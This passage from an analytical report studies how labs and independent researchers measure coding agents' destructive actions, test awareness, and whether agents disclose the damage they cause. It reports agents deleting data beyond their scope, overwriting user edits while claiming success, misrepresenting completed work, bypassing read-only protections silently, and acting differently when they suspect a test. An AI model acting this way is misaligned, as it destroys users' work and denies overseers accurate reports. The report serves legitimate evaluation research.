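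Even an accurate "extremely rarely" can mean quite different things. The engineer from the previous section, who makes 4,600 requests a year, would have the following chance of losing a home directory if every request ran in full-access mode and was equally risky:

| Rate per task | One engineer, one year | A hundred engineers, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 37% |
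| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% | 4.5% |

These rates are invented, and all of them could reasonably be called extremely rare. At the first rate, a company that let a hundred engineers work this way should expect several wiped computers a year. At the last rate, it would probably go two decades between wipes. A user deciding whether to turn on full-access mode needs to know which rate is closest to the real one.

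The count of reports is also unreliable. Many people who lose files never post about it, and one famous post can prompt others to come forward, making losses appear to cluster around a particular release. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers several developers' losses under one heading. Counting such entries would therefore measure the number of news stories rather than losses.

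The agent may not have caused all of the reported damage. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a Mac user described finding the Documents folder empty after using Codex with the sandbox and approval prompts on. The session log contained no command that deleted the files. The computer's Trash had changed five seconds before the first session began, so the user suspected the Codex app itself. If the app was the cause, no test of the model would have caught the problem, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

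For the same reasons, these cases can't show that Sol is more dangerous than Claude or its own predecessors. Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported that GPT-5.4 had started deleting the whole `C:` drive when asked to remove unnecessary files from a project. GPT-5.4 had a higher avoidance score than Sol, but one unconfirmed report can't show which model does this more often. A fair comparison would need the number of losses and tasks for each model, with similar permissions and work.

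OpenAI may now be able to publish something close to this. With GPT-6 Astra, it began running its misalignment monitor on all customer sessions in which the model uses tools, after previously concentrating on its own staff and its training runs. It could report the share of those sessions that the monitor flagged for destroying data, broken down by permission setting. The figure would miss some honest mistakes and include some false flags, but it would let users compare the number of flagged sessions with the total.

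## Whether the agent tells the user what it damaged

Disclosure means that the agent tells the user, unprompted, about damage or an error it caused. This can give the user time to recover lost data, though it doesn't prevent the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for something like it in their written rules, but none of the scores in the earlier sections measures it separately.

### What the written rules require

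OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change a root-level rule, while a user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction.

The rule on scope in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent may not go beyond that scope even if this seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't complete the task within the scope, it must tell the user and ask to expand it. Sol broke this rule when it deleted virtual machines the user hadn't named.

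The other rule, "Control and communicate side effects", covers actions such as deleting files on a user's computer. The agent should avoid irreversible steps where it can, and should prefer steps it can undo itself over ones the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a dry run. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. For a request to "clean the folder", the equivalent would be to run `git clean -n` first and show the user which files would be deleted.

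This rule deals mostly with what the agent should do before it acts, even though its title includes the word "communicate". The main exception is a suggestion that the agent document what it did and how to reverse it. OpenAI's examples for the rule don't include an agent that has deleted the wrong file and has to admit it.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI has reorganized the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the rule on side effects is now a user-level rule, with clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the demotion but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference,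 given what users could already do.

The new version also has a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This is closer to a duty of disclosure than the old rule on side effects was. In both the 2025 version and the new one, the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. This also matters for disclosure, because an agent that thinks a database is fake has little reason to report emptying it.

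One example in the new Spec does involve an admission. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent that has to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means and learns that only bereaved travellers qualify. It may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. This is easier to admit than lost data, because the user would find out about the fee anyway, whereas ten missing lines in `prices.py` might go unnoticed for weeks.

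Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution, which relies more on character and less on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, since mistakes can spread further when the model works on its own, and advises that the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before such an action. Afterwards, Anthropic expects Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and to take ownership of any mistakes. This duty to admit errors is more direct than the one in OpenAI's old rule on side effects, but it is general, applying to a wrong date as much as to a deleted folder.

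Both documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of 596 prompts in OpenAI's public test. All of these prompts are text-only conversations, and OpenAI measures agents' behaviour with other, internal tests, so the 87% doesn't show how the model behaves when it can run `rm -rf`, or what it tells the user afterwards.

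### Scores that stop at the files

As OpenAI describes it, the planted-edit test doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user afterwards, and the names of the reversion scores refer only to edits.

Suppose the user changes the rounding rule in `prices.py` while the agent is adding a discount. The table shows how two kinds of grader would mark five possible runs. One compares the files at the end, and the other also fails any run in which the agent overwrote the user's edit at any point.

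| What happens to the user's edit | What the agent reports | Grader compares final files | Grader also checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves it alone | "Discount added" | pass | pass |
| Agent overwrites it, then restores it | "Discount added" | pass | fail |
| Agent overwrites it, then restores it | The overwrite and the repair | pass | fail |
| Agent overwrites it | "Discount added" | fail | fail |
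| Agent overwrites it | Which lines are gone | fail | fail |

OpenAI doesn't say which kind of grader it uses, but whichever it is, mentioning the accident doesn't change the agent's mark. This is true whether the agent restores the edit or loses it for good.

An agent that silently repairs a file it damaged can still lose some of the user's work. It may restore the file from the copy it read ten minutes earlier, which would leave out any line the user has typed since. If the agent reports only "Discount added", the user has no reason to check the file.

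### A rate for silent damage

A user is worst off when the agent causes damage and doesn't mention it. The rate at which this happens depends on two numbers:

silent damage = (1 − avoidance) × (1 − disclosure given damage)

Avoidance is the share of runs without damage. Disclosure given damage is the share of damaging runs in which the agent tells the user.

Take two invented agents that each damage data in 100 of 1,000 runs. Both have an avoidance score of 0.90.

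| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with damage | 100 | 100 |
| Damage disclosed | 95 | 20 |
| Disclosure given damage | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Silent damage | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 |
| Silent cases per 1,000 runs | 5 | 80 |

B leaves the user unaware of damage 16 times as often as A, yet the published table would show them as equal. If B still reported damage at the same rate, it would have to damage data in only about 6 of 1,000 runs to match A's 5 silent cases. That is an avoidance score of 0.994, and no OpenAI model has scored above 0.90.

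The same calculation could reverse the ranking of real models. Sol's avoidance score was 0.83 and GPT-5.5's was 0.88. If GPT-5.5 disclosed half of its damage, its silent damage rate would be 6%, and Sol's would be lower if it disclosed more than about 65% of its own. OpenAI hasn't published disclosure rates for this test, so the silent damage rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12% for GPT-5.5 and from 0 to 17% for Sol.

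Disclosed damage still harms the user. Suppose a disclosed loss does 30% as much harm as a silent one, because the user can usually recover part of the work. Then A's 1,000 runs do as much harm as 33.5 silent losses (5 + 0.3 × 95), and B's as much as 86 (80 + 0.3 × 20). B has 16 times as many silent losses as A but does only 2.6 times as much harm. If the lost data can't be recovered, disclosure mainly saves the user from relying on data that no longer exists.

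### What Anthropic's audit counts

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit comes closest to measuring silent damage, because it checks specifically for destructive actions that the model didn't disclose. An investigator model receives a short scenario description and acts it out with the model under test, writing the user's messages and, in many sessions, the tool outputs. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores the tested model on many traits.

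The judge sees both the agent's commands and its final message, so it can compare what the agent did with what it told the user. If the agent empties a table of orders and writes "migration complete", the judge can see from the transcript that the message left out the deletion. In sessions with simulated tools, though, the judge can't see damage that the simulator left out of its output.

According to second-hand notes on the Mythos Preview card, the audit found no undisclosed destructive actions by the final model and several by Opus 4.6. These counts are less reliable than figures taken directly from the card, and even if exact, they don't give the disclosure rate. Dividing them by the number of audit sessions would give the rate of silent damage in those scenarios, but measuring how honest the model was would also require the number of destructive actions it disclosed.

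A model can have zero cases of unreported damage either because it reported all the damage it caused or because it caused none. Mythos Preview acted destructively in only 0.3% of simulated production runs, so its zero may mostly reflect how little damage it had to report. Opus 4.6 had several cases, which are more informative in one respect because they show that the model sometimes caused damage and left it out of its report.

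### OpenAI's tests of misleading reports

OpenAI tests for dishonest reports separately from destructive actions. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a coding-deception test, which measures how often a model's final response to a coding task is misleading. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

The card gives the rates only in a chart, and a ratio of four could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit dishonesty, so neither rate would apply to ordinary work. It also ran the test without the standard instructions its products give the model to discourage this behaviour. Customers who use those products should therefore see fewer misleading reports, but a company that builds its own agent on the model may not benefit from those instructions.

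The categories OpenAI lists are all false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. An agent that overwrites the user's rounding rule and then reports "Discount added, all tests pass" makes no false claim, even if it got the tests to pass by removing that rule. OpenAI introduces its list with "including", so the grader may also catch some omissions, but unreported damage isn't a named category.

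A simpler test in the same card does measure an omission. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model acknowledges this in its final message. At maximum effort, Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as Astra. The design would be easy to apply to destructive actions, because the tester knows one fact that the user needs and the grader only has to check whether the message includes it. In the planted-edit test, the message would need to include the fact that the agent had overwritten the edit.

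Astra's better results on both tests are a good sign for its honesty, but they can't be used in the silent damage formula, which requires the share of damaging runs that the agent discloses. A model may be more likely to report a broken tool, such as the search, than its own mistake, such as the lost edit, because only the mistake counts against its work.

There is also some evidence that one model can be more honest about its work than another but less careful. When OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and Sol, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Yet Sol had a lower avoidance score on the planted-edit test. The comparison is loose because one result comes from chat and the other from coding.

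### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

Sol's openness about planned deletions in its chain of thought helped OpenAI's monitors, but the chain of thought is not a message to the user. Sol could write "restoring my version will remove the user's rounding change" in its chain of thought and then tell the user only that the discount is ready. The user would not know that the edit was gone, even though a monitor would have strong evidence against Sol.

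The monitor's flag goes to OpenAI. It helps the user only if OpenAI stops the action or passes on the warning, and a warning is most useful while the editor's undo history still exists.

A model can acknowledge a problem in its reasoning and still mislead the user in its report, as other results in the GPT-5.6 card show. In tasks with unreliable tools or impossible coding requests, OpenAI reviewed cases in which a monitor that read only the reasoning had missed a misleading answer. Sol had recognized that its tools were unavailable, but it often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be transparent. It became clear only in the final response that Sol was presenting unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had gone through.

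OpenAI found a similar mismatch when it tested for unsupported promises of background work. In the few cases that remained with Sol, the reasoning often included a plan to avoid such promises, but the final answer still made a subtle one. Each of Sol's results on this test is based on only two to five positive cases, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do show that a grader has to read the message the user receives, because the answer may not follow the plan in the reasoning.

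The reasoning is more useful for explaining why an agent stayed silent. An agent can disclose damage only if it notices it, so the disclosure rate is itself a product:

disclosure given damage = share noticed × share of noticed damage reported

An agent that notices 60 of the 100 losses it caused and reports all 60 has the same disclosure rate, 0.60, as an agent that notices all 100 and reports only 60. The first agent is inattentive and needs better checks, such as comparing the folder before and after each risky command. Those checks would not help the second agent, which needs training in honesty because it is withholding 40 losses it knows about.

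A grader could often separate these cases by checking whether the chain of thought mentions the loss. This should work fairly well for Sol but less well for Astra, which is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. If this trend continues in later models, testers will have to rely more on what the agent did and what it told the user.

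### The case for scoring disclosure

The strongest reason to publish a disclosure rate is that users act on the agent's report. Few people compare every file after each task, and they will do it less often as agents improve. A sensible user checks the work of an agent that damages something in one run out of ten, but almost nobody checks when the rate is one in a thousand, so the rare loss goes unnoticed unless the agent mentions it. Disclosure therefore matters more for each remaining loss as avoidance scores rise.

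Adding a disclosure measure to the planted-edit test would also take little extra work, because OpenAI already has to determine which runs are destructive to calculate the avoidance score. A grader could read the final message in each destructive run and record whether it mentions the lost edit. This would give a disclosure rate and a silent damage rate from the same runs as the avoidance score.

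The number of damaging runs limits the precision. To distinguish a disclosure rate of 80% from one of 60% at the usual threshold, a tester needs about 39 damaging runs from each model:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/39 + 0.60 × 0.40/39) ≈ 0.20

Measuring disclosure takes about 390 runs per model at an avoidance score of 0.90 and about 3,900 at 0.99, so it becomes harder as the agent becomes more careful.

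The tester could avoid this by starting each run just after the damage. The agent would receive a session in which it has apparently just run `git reset --hard` over the user's edits, and would then finish the task and write its report. Every run would count towards the disclosure rate. OpenAI's Auto-review test already starts in a similar way, just after the reviewer has blocked a command. However, the agent didn't choose the command, and a model may be more willing to report a mistake that looks out of character for it. The tester could check for this by comparing the results with the smaller number of runs in which the agent caused the damage itself.

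### Objections to a disclosure score

Trivial reports could make serious ones easy to miss. An agent could get a perfect disclosure rate by ending every message with "I may have overwritten some of your changes". The disclosure rate is therefore incomplete without the share of harmless runs in which the agent reports damage anyway.

A false-alarm rate that looks excellent in a test may be far too high in daily use. Suppose an agent reports 95% of real damage and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless runs. In the planted-edit test, with damage in 100 of 1,000 runs, it would produce 95 true reports and 18 false ones, so 84% of its reports would be real. In ordinary work, with damage in perhaps 1 of 1,000 tasks, it would produce about 20 false reports for each true one, so fewer than 5% would be real. Users would soon stop reading the reports.

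The report should also reflect the severity of the damage. A user doesn't need to hear that the agent deleted its own temporary file, but should hear about `.env` first. A grader could require the report to name the affected file, describe the loss and appear where the user will see it, rather than as item 14 in a list of 20 changes. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically, and too many damage reports would probably have a similar effect.

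The grader has to know what the agent damaged. This is hard in real use and in replays, where nobody has a full list of what was in the folder. If neither the agent nor the monitor notices that a script followed a link out of the project, the loss isn't counted as either disclosed or undisclosed, and the disclosure rate looks better than it is. The problem mostly disappears in the planted-edit test, because the tester wrote the edits and can check each one. The same is true of tests on a disposable computer full of decoy files. Disclosure rates from controlled tests are therefore more trustworthy than those from real sessions, although the situations are less natural.

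The test also needs to define when the agent must disclose damage. Sol eventually acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the virtual machines might be lost. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on whether the test accepts admissions that come late or only after the user has complained. For recovery, the useful measure is whether the agent discloses the damage without being asked and before it does anything else that could make the loss worse. An admission under questioning is better than a denial, but it should be recorded separately.

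*Giving agents credit for reporting damage could excuse carelessness.* An agent that destroyed something in half of its runs and always said so would have a silent damage rate of zero, though nobody would want to use it. This is a good argument against replacing the avoidance score with the silent damage rate or combining the two into a single grade, but a weak one against publishing both.

Developers already let honest reporting influence their judgments. When Opus 5.5 crossed boundaries in Anthropic's sandbox test, Anthropic rated the attempts as low severity partly because the model had clearly reported them. That is reasonable when the model only read some files. For a deleted database, a reader would want the severity of the loss first and the quality of the report separately, so that a polite apology doesn't make the loss look smaller.

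### Training agents to report their own failures

Carelessness is a more serious worry when scores are used in training than when they are only published in a table, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. If an agent loses 1 point for damaging a file and gains 1 for reporting it, it ends up with the same score as if it had done no damage. If it instead loses the point whenever it reports damage, it can score higher by not reporting it.

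Hiding pays off when the grader often misses it. Let *q* be the chance that the grader detects undisclosed damage, *H* the penalty for hidden damage and *C* the penalty for disclosed damage. Honesty is the better policy for the agent only if

*q* × *H* > *C*

The penalty for hiding damage has to be more than twice the penalty for admitting it if the grader catches half of the hidden cases, and more than ten times as large if it catches a tenth. Training with planted edits has an advantage because the grader can catch nearly all of the hidden cases.

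Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different solution in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, a full account of whether it followed its instructions. They reward the confession only for honesty and keep that reward separate from the reward for the answer, so the model can't make up for bad work by confessing to it, and being frank doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

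The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in training, including tests of reward hacking and scheming. When the model lied or left out its failings in the main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made such admissions modestly more common. OpenAI reported that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is the same kind of figure as the silent damage rate, since it combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it failed to confess.

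A Codex user would learn of damage through a confession only if the user or the product requested one. Codex could request one automatically after any session that included a deletion and show the user the relevant part. But a confession can't reveal damage that the model never noticed. In the July deletions, an agent that believed it had removed a temporary directory could have confessed honestly without mentioning that it had deleted the home directory.

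In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool while they were behaving deceptively, and found that this reduced the harm the agents could do undetected in new environments. A call during the session could stop an agent before its next command, which a confession at the end can't do. But the training concerned covert misbehaviour, and most of the losses in this report look like accidents. An agent trained to report its own scheming may not report a mistyped path.

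Both studies make it plausible that developers could train disclosure directly, and OpenAI's training with a simulated user would be a natural place to do so. When a rollout overwrites the simulated user's edit, the training program can identify the lost lines, so it could reward an accurate report without reducing the penalty for the overwrite. The reversion scores suggest that this training may not carry over to other kinds of damage, since learning to spare edits during a task did little to protect them during a cleanup. Developers would need to test separately whether an agent that had learned to report overwritten lines in `prices.py` also reported a missing home directory.

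## Whether models act differently under test, and what outsiders measured

A test score is useful only if the agent treats the tester's files as it would treat a user's. It may treat them differently if it has test awareness, meaning that it recognizes it may be in a test, whether or not it says so.

As with the simulated workplaces, the error can go either way. An agent that suspects a test may take more care than usual because it expects a grade, or less because it thinks the data isn't real. What the agent thinks the test is for also matters. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent expecting a grade for finishing may take more risks, while one expecting a safety test may refuse work it could have done safely.

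### How much awareness can distort a score

If the agent suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, then

measured failure rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

where *s* is its failure rate when it suspects a test and *u* its failure rate when it doesn't. Users care about *u*. A tester who knows the measured rate and *a* can put limits on *u*, because *s* has to lie between 0 and 1. These are the limits for a measured rate of 17%, which is Sol's on the planted-edit test if the avoidance score counts runs:

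| Share of runs in which the agent suspects a test | Possible failure rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% to 17% |
| 10% | 8% to 19% |
| 50% | 0% to 34% |
| 96% | 0% to 100% |

The limits are worst cases because they allow for an agent that behaves perfectly, or disastrously, every time it suspects a test. If the agent suspects a test in one run out of ten, the score is still usable. The harder problem is measuring *a*, because testers usually estimate it by reading the chain of thought, which misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

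### How often models mention a test

OpenAI measures something slightly broader, which it calls metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. For the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking searched the models' chains of thought for metagaming. Sol did it slightly more often than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. It was very rare in replayed sessions but especially common in impossible coding tasks, which OpenAI uses to test honesty. That is unsurprising, since an agent that keeps failing has good reason to ask whether the task was meant to be possible. The card gives the rates only in charts, and its discussion of them doesn't mention the planted-edit test.

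Thinking about a grader doesn't always change what the agent does, so OpenAI also had the monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how badly such reasoning undermined each result. OpenAI cautioned that this rating is an interpretation of the chain of thought and can't establish cause.

For the Astra card, OpenAI checked the replays for test awareness and found it in 9.6% of Astra's and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models doing real work, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness could.

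Outside testers found much higher rates of test awareness in their own scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at "xhigh" reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

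A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks the targets are fake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules excluded internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But the institute notes that other companies' models had gone out of bounds after wrongly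 judging parts of a real environment to be simulated, so a model that is careless only when it thinks its targets are fake can still do real damage.

In December 2026, the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The remaining 4% are too few to show much about how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

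For this reason, Anthropic declined to report one group of tests in full in its October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes, and Haiku clearly recognized all three kinds of scenario as tests. Because the tests were many variants of three basic stories, Anthropic assumed that Haiku also recognized them when it didn't say so. A model could likewise recognize a planted-edit test built from a few templates without saying so.

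Most of these findings don't concern destructive actions. The clearest exception is the roughly 9% figure for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's simulated production test. The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 measures suspicion, not damage. OpenAI's replays cover deletions together with other misbehaviour. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, the institute's test of Astra concerned attacks on outside software, and the tests Anthropic withheld didn't involve anyone's files.

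### Independent tests of coding agents

Outside research on accidental damage is very new. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one paper that measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked. By November there were several, and four are particularly useful for comparison with the system cards.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper in the review, tested agents on harmless requests that they could easily take too far. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds junk and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Agents in three of the four products tested deleted that file. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) put agents in project folders containing hidden malicious instructions, warnings or tempting shortcuts. Feng and colleagues paired each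 risky task with a harmless twin, to separate agents that avoid harm from agents that can't do the work. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacks only the suspected cause.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs | Failure rate | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 500 | 6, in four products | about 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs | not scored |
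| Hu and colleagues | 716, including 186 with a risky shortcut and no attacker | 13 | apparently one per task and model | 60% to 76% on the 186 | not scored |
| Feng and colleagues | 212, plus their twins | 11, in five agent programs | 86,496 | 19% to 98% of tasks | false reports tested separately |
| Wang and colleagues | 108 rebuilt incidents | 5 | 6,439 | 18% to 33% of runs | counted for two models |

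These rates all count more than deletions. Depending on the study, a failure can also be reading private files, loosening permissions, leaking data or sending money to the wrong place. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another test, 51% of the harms involved deleting, wiping or truncating data. *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, found it in about 20% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs.

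The most direct evidence on destructive actions comes from a small experiment by Wang and colleagues. They ran ten of their destructive-action cases three times each in the actual products, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without approval prompts. Each agent caused harm in 3 of its 30 runs, all in the same case. The files to be copied were placeholders for data stored in iCloud, so the agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copies passed the check the user had asked for, and neither agent detected the problem.

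Neither agent failed in the other nine cases. One of these cases imitated the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes. Both agents asked for permission in that test. With no failures in 27 runs, though, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%.

### Do outsiders rank the models in the same order?

Failure rates on the two tests are hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of runs in Anthropic's simulated production test and 60.2% of the shortcut tasks set by Hu and colleagues, who also count a dangerous command as a failure when it might have done no lasting damage. The models' ranking on each test is more informative.

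Outside results agree with Anthropic's statement that reckless and destructive actions fell significantly. Feng and colleagues recorded harm on 52.8% of tasks for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 20.9% for Opus 4.8.

For OpenAI's models, the outside results differ in direction from the company's own. OpenAI scored Sol below GPT-5.5 on avoidance and found more severity 3 actions in its replays. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, Sol caused harm on fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 in all four agent programs that ran both models, including Codex (63.6% against 70.4%). With about 200 tasks, most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they all favour Sol.

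That study's results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that Sol is more likely than GPT-5.5 to overwrite a user's work. Every risky task in the study involves an attack, either in the user's request or in something the agent reads, and Sol may resist attacks better than GPT-5.5 but overreach more often when nobody is attacking. The overall rates also combine nine kinds of harm, only one of which is destroying or overwriting data.

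Wang and colleagues also found a different order from OpenAI's within the GPT-5.6 family. In incidents without an attacker, Luna caused harm in 20% of runs and Sol in 24%, although Luna had the worse avoidance score in OpenAI's test (0.73 against 0.83). With roughly 144 runs each, the four-point gap could easily be noise, but these results give no sign that Sol, the larger model, is safer outside OpenAI's test.

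### What outsiders found about disclosure

Wang and colleagues come closer than any of the system cards to publishing a disclosure rate. Their program inspected the files, databases and sent messages to determine whether harm had occurred, and they then compared the agent's account with the result. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of 49 harmful runs (37%) for Luna and 77 of 136 (57%) for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

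These figures cover every kind of harm, including some that the agent couldn't have noticed, so they don't measure honesty alone. They suggest that unreported damage is common. Luna apparently overwrites something in 27 of every 100 runs. If it failed to report overwriting planted edits at the same rate, the user wouldn't be told in about 10 of those 27 runs. The true number could be quite different, because an overwritten edit is easier to notice than a hidden recipient on an email.

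The researchers also had a judging model read 164 harmful runs by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had seen evidence of the danger before it acted, such as a list of empty placeholder files. But the agent's own text did not name the danger beforehand in any of the 164 runs, so a monitor that searched the chain of thought for an admission would have found nothing.

Feng and colleagues test for false reports in a separate category with its own tasks. In their other tasks, an agent that destroys data gets the same mark whether or not it tells the user, as in OpenAI's planted-edit test.

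### What it would take to repeat a system-card test

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the tasks, prompts, tool set-up, grader and number of runs. The independent studies show how much each of these can affect the results.

Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios with and without a prompt passage stating what the user had authorized. Removing the passage raised the failure rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% for another model in Claude Code. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand and treat the change as an upper bound, and the effect was much smaller when they also varied other features. Still, the twelve-point change for Sonnet 4.6 is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol on avoidance, and OpenAI has not published the cautious prompts it used with earlier models.

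The *tool set-up* includes the program that runs the model and that program's standing instructions. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28% of tasks in a minimal agent program and 77% in Codex, although it could complete the harmless versions of those tasks equally well in both. The researchers blame some failures on Codex's instructions to keep going until the problem is solved. In one run, Kimi K3 recognized that a change would expose customers' data, considered pausing, and then decided that its instructions didn't allow it to stop and ask.

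Feng and colleagues run each task four times and count it as failed if any run causes harm. Opus 4.8 failed 20.9% of tasks, so the share of its runs that were harmful could be as low as 5.2%, if each failed task had one harmful run, or as high as 20.9%, if all four were harmful. OpenAI doesn't say whether its avoidance score combines runs in a similar way.

Here is what the two companies have disclosed about three of their tests:

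| | OpenAI, planted edits | OpenAI, replays | Anthropic, simulated production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | general description | private sessions, with a few cases summarized | general description |
| Prompts | not published | Codex's own, not printed in the card | not published |
| Tool set-up | not described | simulator described | simulated tools, with the simulating model named for Opus 4.7 |
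| Grader | what it measures, but no formula | severity levels defined, with examples | two kinds of failure defined |
| Number of runs | not given | 54,218 per model for Sol and Astra | not given |

Outsiders could build tests similar to any of these but couldn't check the published scores. The independent studies are more open. Feng and colleagues have released their code and tasks, and Wang and colleagues have released their session logs as well.

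The usual reason for keeping tasks private is that published tests leak into training data, which could let a model score well by remembering the answers. OpenAI doesn't give this reason for the planted-edit test, but elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card it calls a biology test "uncontaminated" and notes that the test has never been published. OpenAI also compares contaminated tests to those in which a model reasons that it is being tested, so publishing the tasks could make both problems worse.

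This is a good reason to withhold most of the tasks, but not the number of runs, the scoring formula or a few sample tasks. Publishing those would help outsiders without revealing the other tasks. Researchers can also measure the leak. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each rebuilt incident and asked which real event it came from. The models identified only 12 of 108, and agents repeated the harm in those 12 about as often as in the others. That is reassuring for now, but later models may train on the published versions.

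Replays are also difficult because the sessions contain employees' or customers' private work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, avoided this problem by using coding sessions that programmers had made public. They cut each session partway through and had a second model play the user and the tools for a few more turns, steering the session towards a chosen temptation. With 100 sessions, three temptations and three models, they ran 900 tests. No model said outright that it was in a test, and only five runs contained any suspicion of one, a rate no higher than in the untouched sessions (1 in 100).

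None of the three temptations was a deletion, but one required the agent to edit a read-only file. All three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs. When the researchers added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 runs. Disclosure wasn't scored here either, but in Terra's worst run, the agent removed two layers of protection and never mentioned it again in the remaining sixty messages.
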